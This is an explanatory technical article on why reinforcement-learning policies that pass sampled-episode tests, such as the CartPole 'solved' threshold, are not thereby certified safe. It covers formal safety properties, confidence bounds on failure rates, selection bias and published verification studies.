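# Why passing a test on sampled episodes does not certify a reinforcement-learning policy

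## Episodes, "solved" thresholds and safety properties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a physical machine. At any moment the environment is in some state, a list of numbers that determines what can happen next. The agent receives an observation of that state, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. *Basic Usage*, the Farama Foundation's introductory guide to Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, lists moving a robot, pressing a button on a game controller and making a trading decision as examples of actions. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is often a neural network and sometimes a decision tree, a nested series of yes-or-no questions about the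 observation. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward.

A rollout is one run of a policy from one start state. An episode is a rollout that ends at failure, success or a time limit, and the environment draws its start state at random from a fixed distribution. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. The horizon is the number of steps over which the policy is tested or a property is required to hold. It can differ from an episode's time limit, and treating the two as the same often causes confusion.

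The usual way to judge a trained policy is to run it for a fixed number of episodes and compare the average return with a pass mark. A safety engineer would instead ask whether any start state that can occur leads to a failure. Cart-pole, a small balancing task, is simple enough that both requirements can be written down exactly.

### The cart-pole task

A cart slides along a frictionless track, with an upright pole attached by an unpowered hinge. The policy has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page lists four state variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle from vertical and angular velocity. At each step, the policy must push the cart left or right with the same fixed force, so even a perfect policy keeps the cart jittering.

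At the start of an episode, the environment draws each of the four variables uniformly from between −0.05 and 0.05. The angle is in radians, so the pole starts less than three degrees from vertical. The episode ends in failure when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans more than 12 degrees (about 0.2094 radians) from vertical. Otherwise it ends at the time limit, which is 500 steps in the current version, CartPole-v1, and 200 in the older CartPole-v0. Each step is 0.02 seconds of simulated time, so these limits are ten and four seconds.

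A safety property has to use the failure limits, not the observation ranges in the documentation, which extend twice as far, to 4.8 units and 24 degrees. Gymnasium also separates termination, where the pole or cart has crossed a limit, from truncation, where time has run out. An episode truncated at step 500 earns the full score even if the pole is leaning 11.9 degrees and still falling.

The environment gives a reward of 1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps in the episode. The maximum is 500 on v1 and 200 on v0.

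The physics is deterministic, so the environment's only randomness is in the start state. If the policy is also deterministic, the four starting numbers determine the whole episode. Such a policy divides the start region, a four-dimensional box with sides of 0.1, into points from which it survives and points from which it fails. A test of 100 episodes checks 100 points in that box.

### What "solved" means

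The pass marks come from OpenAI Gym, the library that preceded Gymnasium. The OpenAI Gym wiki's *Leaderboard*, a user-edited page, defines solving CartPole-v0 as an average reward of 195 over 100 consecutive trials. It sets similar marks for other tasks, such as 200 over 100 trials for a simulated lunar lander. The current documentation gives registered thresholds of 195 for CartPole-v0 and 475 for CartPole-v1. The Farama Foundation's *Register and Make* page describes such a threshold as the reward at which an agent counts as having learnt the environment. The registered threshold does not include a number of episodes, so practitioners carry over the leaderboard's convention of 100 to v1. An older version of the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page lists the thresholds as 200 for v0 and 500 for v1, the highest returns possible.

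The leaderboard ranked most cart-pole entries by "episodes before solve", which measures how quickly an algorithm learned. One entry is listed at zero because its author used a preset formula and trained nothing. The "solved" threshold was a way to compare learning algorithms and did not address safety.

On v1, a policy can pass while falling short of the maximum by an average of 25 steps per episode, or 2,500 steps over the whole test. For example, a policy that drops the pole after ten steps in five episodes and lasts the full 500 steps in the other 95 passes with a mean of 475.5. A policy that drops the pole at step 480 in every episode also passes, without one successful run. v0 allows less failure. If all other episodes run to full length, a policy with two ten-step failures passes with a mean of 196.2, but a third lowers the mean to 194.3 and the policy fails.

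*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) set an explicit limit on failures in its experiments, which used a modified cart-pole with longer episodes and extra rewards or penalties on parts of the track. A policy solved the task if it reached a target average over 100 consecutive episodes with fewer than five failed ones. This rule is stricter than an average alone because it limits failures directly, but a policy can still pass with four failures in a hundred episodes.

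### Writing safety down

A formal safety property starts from a safe set, the states in which nothing has gone wrong. For cart-pole these are the states with the cart within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical, at any velocity. Write S₀ for the set of permitted start states, sₜ for the state after t steps of the policy, and n for the horizon. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, a method for repairing decision-tree policies, use this definition of bounded safety:

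> for all s₀ ∈ S₀ and all t ≤ n: sₜ ∈ Safe

A safety property requires every rollout from every permitted start state to stay in the safe set for the first n steps. It is false if even one start state fails. When a proof does not reach the full horizon, the number of steps it covers, called verified safe steps, is still informative.

Unbounded safety drops the limit on time:

> for all s₀ ∈ S₀ and all t ≥ 0: sₜ ∈ Safe

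Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, define the same requirement using a set of bad states that no trajectory may ever enter. They call a system unsafe if there is a counterexample, meaning a finite run that ends in a bad state. Simulated rollouts cannot establish unbounded safety, however many are run, although a single one that reaches a bad state refutes it.

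Their definition also allows for disturbances. The next state is the output of the physics plus an error from a permitted set, and the observation may also contain an error. In their example of a car that follows another, the sensor readings of distance and speed may be off by a small fixed amount. One start state then has many possible rollouts, and the property must hold for all of them. Standard cart-pole has neither kind of disturbance.

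Some tasks need a different property, because the aim is to get somewhere. In MountainCarContinuous, a weak-engined car has to swing back and forth in a valley until it has the energy to reach the top of the right-hand hill. For this kind of task König and colleagues require

> for all s₀ ∈ S₀ there is some t ≤ n: sₜ ∈ Goal

A policy can be safe without reaching its goal. Bacci and colleagues point out that a following car that always brakes never hits the car ahead but is useless. This conflict hardly arises on cart-pole, where the environment rewards only the steps up to failure. Cart-pole is therefore a favourable case for judging safety by return, because when a high average return conflicts with a safety proof, a badly chosen reward is not the reason.

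The strength of a safety proof depends on the sets it uses. In their cart-pole experiments, Bacci and colleagues removed the limit on the cart's position and judged safety only by the pole's angle. A policy that is safe by this definition may still move the cart past 2.4 units, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Two proofs about "cart-pole" are comparable only if they share a start set, a safe set, a horizon and a model of the physics.

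### Claims in order of strength

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety requirements for robots into three levels. The strictest are hard constraints, which must hold at every step up to the horizon whatever the noise. Next are constraints that must hold with probability at least p. The weakest are soft constraints, where violations are penalized in the objective or only their expected total over a trajectory must stay below a limit. A threshold on mean return belongs at the weakest level because it also constrains an average.

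Claims about a tested policy need a finer scale that separates facts about a sample from inferences beyond it. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest, using the 500-step version of cart-pole.

| Claim | What has to hold | Failures that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return above a threshold | The average over 100 sampled episodes is at least 475 | Some inside the sample, any number outside it |
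| No failure in N sampled episodes | All N episodes last 500 steps | Any start state outside the sample |
| Failure probability below ε, with stated confidence | A new random episode fails with probability below ε, by a method that is rarely wrong | A share of episodes below ε, or a larger share if the sample was unlucky |
| Bounded safety | Every start state in the box survives n steps | Only failures after step n |
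| Unbounded safety | Every start state in the box survives forever | None, as long as the model is right |

The mean, the clean sample and the probability bound are all weak safety properties, because a policy can meet any of them while some of its possible rollouts fail. In the mean, long episodes can offset short ones. A clean sample rules out this offsetting, but it covers only the start states that the environment happened to draw. The probability bound applies beyond the sample, but it explicitly allows some failure and has a small chance of being wrong.

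An optional setting in Gymnasium changes what the threshold tests by changing the reward. It replaces the usual reward with 0 for ordinary steps and −1 for the step on which the episode terminates, and the registered threshold becomes 0. The same policy and episodes then pass only if no sampled episode fails, because any failure makes the average negative.

The order in the table depends on the horizon of the safety property. Bounded safety over 500 steps implies the pass mark, because it guarantees a perfect score on any sample from the start box. Bounded safety over ten steps does not, since a policy could drop the pole at step 11 every time and score a mean of 11. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the claim that a policy is "verified safe" guarantees unless it states the horizon.

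The middle safety level defined by Brunke and colleagues applies to each time step separately. If a constraint holds with probability 0.999 at each of 500 steps, and episodes continue after a violation, up to half of the episodes could contain a violation, because the violations could fall in different episodes. The failure probability per episode is a different and usually more useful figure. Holding "with probability one" is also slightly weaker than holding "for all" starting states, because a single failing point in a continuous start region has probability zero but still breaks bounded safety.

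### One decision or the whole loop

Many tools that verify reinforcement-learning policies check narrower properties than those above. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which examines a single decision, from multi-step verification, which examines the policy and its environment together over time.

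A step-wise check determines whether the policy network f maps any input in a set X to an output in a set Y of unsafe outputs. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and can go forward, left or right. X contains the sensor readings for that situation and every reading that bounded noise could produce from them. The property holds if the network scores left or right above forward for every reading in X. The check doesn't model how the robot moves, so general-purpose neural network verifiers can perform it.

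A multi-step check for the same robot tests whether any run from a set of start states reaches a collision. This check has to account for the robot's movement, because each action changes the inputs the policy will face next. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long horizon as small errors compound. In cart-pole, for example, a policy might always push toward the side to which the pole is falling. Each push is sensible, but the cart could still drift a little further to the right with every correction until it passes 2.4 units. A check that only compared each push with the lean of the pole would not detect the drift.

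Whole-loop checks need a model of the environment, and the computation they require grows quickly with the horizon. Bacci and colleagues tested a shortcut that analyses the network alone and adds the environment afterwards. They computed the ranges of observations for which the network could choose each action, then used those ranges as rules for the moving system. On every test problem, the method either ran out of time or gave an inconclusive answer.

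Step-wise methods are still more mature than multi-step ones. Only three entries in the survey's comparison of tools and methods are multi-step, and the field has no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. The survey's performance comparison includes policies trained on cart-pole, but it measures robustness to sensor noise at individual decisions, so a policy could pass every check and still let the pole fall.

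## What a passed test over sampled episodes shows

A pass mark on mean return works as a budget of lost steps. On CartPole-v1 the budget is 2,500 steps over 100 episodes. An episode that ends at step m costs 500 − m steps. If k episodes fail at that step and the rest run to full length, the policy passes as long as

> k × (500 − m) ≤ 2,500

On CartPole-v0 the budget is 500 steps, and a failed episode that lasts m steps uses up 200 − m of them, so the budget allows more failures when the pole falls later.

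| Step at which the pole falls | Failures allowed in 100 episodes, v1 | Failures allowed in 100 episodes, v0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 |
| 150 | 7 | 10 |
| 195 | 8 | 100 |
| 250 | 10 | – |
| 400 | 25 | – |
| 450 | 50 | – |
| 475 | 100 | – |

A policy that drops the pole at step 475 in every episode gets almost the same mean score as one that fails at step 10 in five episodes and balances well in the rest. The first probably has a slow drift or a growing wobble that affects every start state, while the second fails from a small set of start states.

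An episode in which the pole falls exactly on step 500 still gets a perfect score of 500, because the terminating step also earns a reward. An episode that reaches the time limit without a fall returns the same 500, so a tester who wants to count failures has to check the termination signal as well as the return.

Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) write in *OpenAI Gym*, the paper that introduced the library, that pass thresholds were set "in an ad-hoc way" for each environment, for example at 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves.

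Because of sampling error, a policy can also pass with a true mean below 475. A policy that fails at step 10 from 8% of start states has a true mean of 460.8, but it passes whenever a sample of 100 episodes contains five or fewer failures, which happens 18% of the time. If the sample mean is 475, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true mean above 413 with 95% confidence, assuming only that episodes are independent and returns lie between 0 and 500. That bound is useful for judging performance, but it gives little information about how often the pole falls.

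### No failures in N episodes

A stricter test requires every sampled episode to survive. Suppose the policy fails in a random episode with probability p. It survives one episode with probability 1 − p and, if the episodes are independent, all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The standard bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

> (1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

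The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 clean episodes the bound is 2.95%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. In medicine, the same approximation is known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of a zero complication rate, or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves.

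The 95% describes the test procedure, meaning that a policy with a failure rate above the bound would produce a sample with no failures less than 5% of the time. Policies with lower but still worrying failure rates often pass. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure, and one that fails in 0.1% has a 90% chance.

A policy can pass a short test without a single failure and still have a high failure rate. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, sets the number of evaluation episodes for CartPole-v0 to ten, and ten episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. It also warns that conventions differ. For 20 successes in 20 trials,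 a two-sided 95% interval includes failure rates of up to 16.8%, so a bound should be reported with the convention used to calculate it.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of failure-free episodes needed to rule out a given failure rate. The last column assumes a physical cart-pole that runs ten-second episodes without a break.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean episodes, 95% confidence | Clean episodes, 99% confidence | Running time at 95% |
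|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 11 months |
| 1 in ten million | 30 million | 46 million | 9.5 years |

Running this many episodes is practical in simulation for a task that needs as little compute as cart-pole. König and colleagues sampled 100 million start states when they searched their policies for failures. On hardware, this kind of testing soon becomes impractical for failure rates below one in a thousand.

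If the sample contains k failures, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding upper bound, which is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance. One failure in 100 episodes gives a bound of 4.7%, and five failures, which the v1 pass mark allows if they come at step 10, give 10.2%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying the reliability of reinforcement-learning policies, applies the same calculation to a simulated four-legged robot. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, but the number of episodes needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

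Passing a test over sampled episodes quickly rules out grossly unreliable policies. A policy that fails in one episode in ten has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure. The bound on the failure rate does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, and the tester needs no equations for the physics. The test runs the policy and environment together, so it picks up compounding errors that a check of single decisions misses. Any failure it finds is a real one in the tested system. Proof methods usually lack at least one of these advantages. Statistical model checking, which uses independent simulated runs to bound the probability of a violation, builds on the same arithmetic.

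### Which episodes and which policy the bound covers

The derivation multiplied N survival probabilities, which is valid only if the episodes are independent. A simulator that draws a new start state each time meets this condition, but physical trials often do not. *Physical AI* says robot trials may be correlated because of shared setups, shared operators or continuous operation. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, has no resets between jobs, so each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind. It recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or modelling the dependence among jobs. If 100 clean jobs come from ten runs, and the jobs within a run always succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the bound on the share of bad runs is 26%.

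Careless use of seeds can make the episodes in a simulated test dependent on each other. A seed is a number that fixes the output of a random-number generator, and researchers set seeds so that others can repeat their results. If a script resets cart-pole with the same seed before every episode, all 100 episodes start in the same state, and a deterministic policy produces the same rollout 100 times.

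The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the start states. Gymnasium lets the user widen the start range when resetting cart-pole, and the Farama Foundation's example doubles it, from ±0.05 to ±0.1 in each variable. Cart-pole has four state variables, so the wider box of start states has 16 times the volume of the standard one. A policy could pass every test episode on the standard box and still fail from every start state in the other 94% of the wider box. Increasing N does not help, because no test episode starts there.

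The distribution of starting states in a test can shift unnoticed. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained policies on a physical cart-pole to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. After each training episode they updated the policy, then tested it from wherever the cart and pole were left. As the data grew, the update took longer and the swinging pole lost more energy before the test began, so later policies probably faced harder starts. Measured performance declined slightly between about episodes 120 and 200 in all five training runs, which Lange and colleagues attribute to the changing starts. Later in training, a few policies scored very badly in episodes that mostly began near the end of the track, then performed normally from other starts.

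The tested policy also has to be the deployed one. Many algorithms learn a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, or that sometimes acts at random to explore. Testers often switch the randomness off and run the greedy version, which always takes the action it rates highest. Passing that test supports deploying only the greedy version. On the physical cart-pole, taking a random action about once every 20 steps regularly made the pole fall within 20 seconds, though the same policies balanced it for several minutes without a mistake when they acted greedily.

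A policy that gives pushing left and pushing right some probability in every state has a tiny chance of pushing right at every step until the pole falls. It therefore violates bounded safety from every start state at any horizon long enough for the pole to fall, however well it scores.

### Choosing a policy by its test score

The zero-failure bound assumes that the policy was fixed before the test. Reinforcement-learning practitioners often use the test to decide which policy to keep. This leads to an error statisticians call the winner's curse, in which the policy with the best score is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its quality.

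A programmer may stop training the first time the policy passes. Brockman and colleagues suggested measuring learning time as the number of episodes before average performance exceeds a threshold, and the OpenAI Gym wiki ranks cart-pole entries by this measure. If the programmer averages over the latest 100 training episodes, the policy may have changed many times during those episodes. The average then covers several policies, and the last one, which the programmer keeps, may have run for a single episode or none. The 100-episode window also moves forward one episode at a time, so a long training run offers many chances to pass.

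The effect remains when each test evaluates one fixed policy on fresh episodes. The policy described above, which fails at step 10 from 8% of start states, has an 18% chance of passing a single test. If training produces ten successive versions that are all this bad, and each is tested on its own 100 episodes, there is an 86% chance that at least one passes.

Stopping early can be sound if the test allows for it, as sequential tests do. They let the experimenter check the results repeatedly and stop once the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the overall error rate below a chosen limit. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which compares robot policies, evaluates such a procedure by how often it reports a false improvement, how often it misses a real one and how many trials it needs on average. The first-pass rule does not keep the rate of false passes below a chosen limit.

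Researchers also choose among checkpoints, copies of the policy saved during training. This is useful because performance often falls as well as rises. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained policies on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs per task. They compared three ways of choosing a policy: taking the last one, the one with the best recent training episodes, or the one that scored best in separate validation episodes. To judge the choices, they estimated every policy's return from 500 start states that the validation had not used. Validation chose a better policy than either alternative in about two-thirds of comparisons, and its advantage grew when performance had dropped further from its peak.

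The validation used only five episodes per policy. That was enough to find policies with a high mean return, but it gave almost no information about the rare failures of the chosen policy. Five episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, even before accounting for selection.

Larger evaluation sets make scores depend less on luck. With too few episodes, a checkpoint that gets easy starts can become the new "best" model and wrongly prolong training. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), a study of agents that share control of a task with a partner, addresses this problem. The study ran selected agents on up to 100 fixed seeds and found that 50 were enough to separate typical improvements from variation between seeds. Reusing the same 50 seeds makes comparisons fairer because every checkpoint faces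 the same starts. Over many comparisons, though, it also favours checkpoints that happen to suit those starts, so the final score needs new seeds.

Work on reinforcement learning for language models offers similar advice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives a margin of error of ±16.3 percentage points for a success rate near 50% measured on 36 samples, and ±4.4 points on 500. It advises never selecting a checkpoint on the smaller set. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), selecting checkpoints by peak score rather than fixing them in advance raised average results by 1.7 to 2.0 points. Part of such a gain may be real, because some checkpoints are better than others, but a fresh test is needed to separate that part from luck.

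#### An example with 53 candidates

König and colleagues trained 21 tree policies with one method and 32 with another, then kept three policies from each group, each with a mean return of at least 490 over 30 episodes. They chose high scorers to compare return with verified safety, but their results also show what would happen if someone treated the selection score as a safety test.

A mean of 490 over 30 episodes allows 300 lost steps. A fall at step 10 costs 490, so a candidate with even one such failure misses the mark. Suppose that all 53 candidates are equally bad, and each fails at step 10 in one episode out of ten. A given candidate survives 30 episodes with probability 0.9^30, or 4.2%. Among 53 candidates, about two will do so on average, and the chance that at least one does is

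> 1 − (1 − 0.042)^53 ≈ 0.90

Applying the zero-failure formula to that candidate gives a failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, but its true rate is 10%, the same as every other candidate's. Selecting a candidate this way makes the bound wrong nine times in ten, when it should be wrong at most one time in 20.

One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among the 53 candidates, so that the bound is valid whichever one wins. The bound then rises from 9.5% to 20.7%, and returning it to 9.5% takes 70 clean episodes per candidate. The other remedy is to select a winner on the original 30 episodes and test it on new ones. Thirty new clean episodes restore the 9.5% bound, and 1,000 lower it to 0.3%. This second remedy usually takes fewer episodes because only one policy needs the long test. If the winner fails and the tester moves on to the next candidate, however, the new episodes also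 become part of the selection.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same principle to decision policies learned from existing data. Keeping the test outcomes away from the optimizer is enough to avoid the winner's curse during evaluation. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers state which environments they use for training and which for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation environments. Gym had no such separation. Brockman and colleagues acknowledged that, without a hidden test set, users could overfit to a task by tuning their parameters, and they relied on published write-ups and code to expose this overfitting.

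### Small failure regions and long deployments

A properly run test with fresh episodes can still miss small failure regions. Suppose the bad start states fill a fraction v of the start box and lead to a fall at step 10. The expected return is then 500 − 490v, which drops below 475 only if the region fills more than 5.1% of the box.

A region far smaller than that can still cover a noticeable share of each variable's range. If a block of bad starts covered a tenth of the range of each of the four variables, it would fill 0.1^4, or one ten-thousandth, of the box. The expected return would fall from 500 to 499.95, and a test of 100 episodes would miss the block 99% of the time, while a test of 1,000 would miss it 90% of the time. With ten state variables, a block covering a tenth of each range would fill one ten-billionth of the box. Falls late in the episode are even harder to see in the mean,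 because each one removes fewer steps.

Training adjusts the policy to increase expected return, so the small effect on the mean also weakens training. Removing the block would gain a twentieth of a step per episode on average. Ordinary training draws a start from the block only once in 10,000 episodes on average, so the policy gets little practice there.

In deployment, rare failures add up. With a failure rate of p per episode, the chance of at least one failure in M independent episodes is

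> 1 − (1 − p)^M

If a policy passes 1,000 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 episodes is 95%. The chance is the same for any N test episodes followed by N more, because the bound is defined as the failure rate at which a policy has a 5% chance of passing all N. The policy's true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the test does not show that.

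In a large fleet, even a very low failure rate produces regular failures. A thousand machines that each run 1,000 episodes a day complete a million episodes daily. If the policy fails once in a million episodes, the fleet averages one failure a day. If it fails once in ten million, the fleet averages one failure every ten days, and ruling out any higher rate takes 30 million episodes without a failure, which is a month of running the whole fleet.

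A buyer might reasonably ask for a 95% chance of no failures during a deployment of M episodes. This requires a failure rate below about 0.051/M per episode. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 58 times as many test episodes as the deployment will have, all without a failure. Retraining the policy restarts the count, because the earlier episodes tested only the old one.

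## High-scoring policies that fail in episodes the test did not draw

Failure regions this small occur in trained policies, including some with perfect test scores. An early example comes from a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around the screen and the player loses if the paddle misses it at the bottom edge. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a neural network that reached the maximum score of 250 steps in each of 50 games. They then trained a 31-node decision tree to imitate the network, and the tree also played perfectly.

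Bastani and colleagues then used Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution, to look for any start from which the tree loses. It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it. The network did not lose from that start, so the fault came from the imitation, but they could not tell whether the network had faults elsewhere. They could fix the tree's failure by adding a rule at the top of the tree for the affected states or by making the paddle slightly longer. After either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed is above a set minimum.

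### A perfect cart-pole score and a ten-step proof

The imitation method, VIPER, runs the current tree, records which action the network would have taken in each state the tree visits, and fits a new tree to all the records so far. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree. Trees suit verification because each leaf assigns one action to a box-shaped region of states, whereas a network's decision boundaries are much harder to describe.

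On cart-pole, the network averaged the maximum return of 200 over 100 rollouts, and a tree with a single yes-or-no question and two leaves matched it. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the pole never leans too far from any start in the standard box. They wrote this down as an unbounded safety property, then proved something weaker:

- The proof covers the first ten steps.
- It replaces the true physics with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright.
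- It limits the pole's angle but not the cart's position. They had trained this policy to keep the cart moving to the right, as a toy version of a walking robot that should go fast without falling.

Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds. The proof covers ten steps, which is a fifth of a second of simulated time, or 5% of a 200-step episode. Under the standard physics and the 12-degree limit, a policy that always pushes the same way from rest drops the pole at about the ninth step. A ten-step proof therefore rules out little more than policies that ignore the pole.

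Neither the test nor the proof covers the policy's behavior after step ten from a start state that was not sampled. The 100 rollouts cover 200 steps from 100 start states, and the proof covers the first ten steps from every start state.

Bastani and colleagues also found that a policy with a perfect score can be unstable. They trained a second cart-pole policy, a decision tree, without the rightward motion and tried to prove it stable, meaning that the cart and pole settle at the centre, upright and at rest, from every start close enough to that state. The tree scored a perfect 200, but neither it nor the network it imitated was stable. This is possible because a perfect score only requires the pole to stay above a certain height. An unstable policy does not necessarily drop the pole, but small deviations may persist or grow and lead to failure late in the episode.

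They obtained a stable tree by imitating a controller from classical control theory and letting the tree vary the force. The tree scored a perfect 200, but their stability proof covers only starts with every variable within 0.03 of zero, which make up 13% of the volume of the standard start box. The proof also uses an approximation of the physics.

### What a 200-step check found

König and colleagues applied a checker that can cover more steps to trees made by VIPER and by SYMPOL, a method that trains decision trees directly by reinforcement learning. The checker tracks how whole sets of states change under the policy and the physics. They set the horizon at 200 steps and counted a failure if either the pole or the cart crossed its limit.

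The six trees that König and colleagues selected for a mean return of at least 490 over 30 episodes also averaged close to the maximum over 1,000 episodes. The researchers also recorded the lowest return in those 1,000 episodes, but they point out that even a minimum of 500 does not show that a policy is safe. The checker proved all six trees safe for the first ten steps, but none for all 200. For one tree, the proof covered only 27 steps, about half a second.

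A policy that lacks a proof does not necessarily fail. The checker works with sets that can be slightly larger than the true ones, so it can report a violation that no real episode produces. It also ran out of memory on some trees before finishing. König and colleagues therefore searched separately for real failures by simulating episodes from up to 100 million random start states. The table lists the checker's results and the simulation results separately, and names the VIPER trees after their depth.

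| Tree | Method | Real failures found before step 200 | Proved safe for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | VIPER | Yes | No |
| d9 | VIPER | None | No |
| d10 | VIPER | 12 in 100 million starts | No |
| s1, s2, s3 | SYMPOL | None reported | No |

Two of the six high scorers are therefore known to be unsafe, and the other four remain undecided. A wider search of all 21 VIPER trees found failures in 20 of them. Since d3 and d10 are the only selected trees with reported failures, d9 must be the tree where the search found none. If none of its 100 million starts failed, its failure rate over 200 steps is below about 3 in 100 million at 95% confidence, which is strong statistical evidence but not proof that it is safe.

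Most of the trees behind the figure of 20 out of 21 were not high scorers. The 21 trees ranged from two leaves to 128, and only three reached a mean of 490. An ordinary test would have exposed some of the others, since a mean below 490 implies that some episodes ended early. The result does show that we can infer little from the ten-step proof about later steps in trees made by the same method. It does not contradict that proof, which concerned a different tree, a different teacher network and only the pole's angle.

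#### The chance of finding d10's failures

At 12 failures in 100 million starts, d10 fails before step 200 in about 1.2 out of every ten million episodes. The chance that a test of 1,000 episodes contains at least one of these failures is

> 1 − (1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷)^1,000 ≈ 0.012%

With the usual 100 episodes it is about 0.0012%. The number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure is

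> ln(20) / (1.2 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 25 million

Twelve failures give only a rough estimate of the rate. The 95% interval is about 6 to 21 failures per 100 million starts, so the required number of episodes is between 14 and 48 million. A physical cart-pole running four-second episodes without a break would take a little over three years to complete 25 million.

The failures hardly affect the score. Each shortens its episode by at most 500 steps, so together they lower the mean return by no more than 0.00006. If the bad starts formed a single block with the same proportions as the start box, the block would span about 2% of each variable's range.

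#### Return compared with verified steps

König and colleagues conclude that average return neither shows whether a policy is safe nor ranks policies by safety. The evidence for the first claim is strong, because d3 and d10 are counterexamples. The evidence for the second is weaker. They had selected all six trees for having nearly the same return, so return could hardly have ranked them. Across a wider range of scores, policies with higher returns may well tend to be safer.

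The number of verified steps can also understate how long a tree stays safe. For 18 trained trees, König and colleagues took the part of the start box that led to the first apparent violation, divided it into 16 pieces and checked each piece separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every piece passed the step at which the original check had stopped, so the checker's approximation had made the first count too low. The tree with 27 verified steps may therefore be safe for longer, and differences between trees partly reflect how easy each is to analyse.

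Return and verified steps can also move in opposite directions. König and colleagues retrained 12 SYMPOL trees, each in two equivalent versions, using the regions where the proofs had failed. The mean number of steps verified from every start state rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, while the mean return, which measures how long a policy balances the pole, fell from 496 to 423, below the pass mark of 475.

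### Failures in other published policies

Many failing policies are far easier to catch than d10. *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a cart-pole policy for a harder task, in which the cart also has to reach a given location. The policy failed in 515 of 50,000 simulated runs, or 1.03%, though a run could fail without the pole falling. At that rate, a test of 100 episodes would contain no failures about 36% of the time. The learning method also guaranteed a success probability of at least 95.3%, which is lower than the 98.97% observed in simulation.

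Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, tested all the official policies in RL Baselines3 Zoo for four simulated walking robots whose environments define "healthy" states. The Zoo is a public collection of trained agents that researchers can download and use as reference points. A robot is healthy, roughly, while its body stays within a permitted range of heights and, for some robots, tilts. For example, the body of the one-legged Hopper must stay above 0.7 metres. The environments reward every healthy step with a bonus, so the training reward already includes the safety condition.

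The audit ran each policy from random starts and checked whether any run reached an unhealthy state. A policy passed if its runs showed with 99% confidence that its failure probability was at most 1%. The table names each policy by its training algorithm.

| Robot | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | None | A2C, SAC, TD3, TQC |
| Ant (four legs) | ARS | A2C, PPO, SAC, TD3, TQC, TRPO |
| Walker2d (two legs) | TD3 | A2C, PPO, SAC, ARS, TQC, TRPO |
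| Hopper (one leg) | PPO, TD3, ARS, TQC | A2C, SAC, TRPO |

Of the 25 policies, 19 failed. Every failure occurred in an actual simulated run, so none of the results depends on an approximation of the physics. However, the audit does not give failure rates, and it marks a policy that falls in half its runs the same as one that falls very rarely. The results therefore do not show that all 19 policies fail in more than 1% of episodes. According to Curcio and colleagues, a policy must complete well over 1,000 consecutive runs without a violation to pass. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs, so it would probably be counted as a failure.

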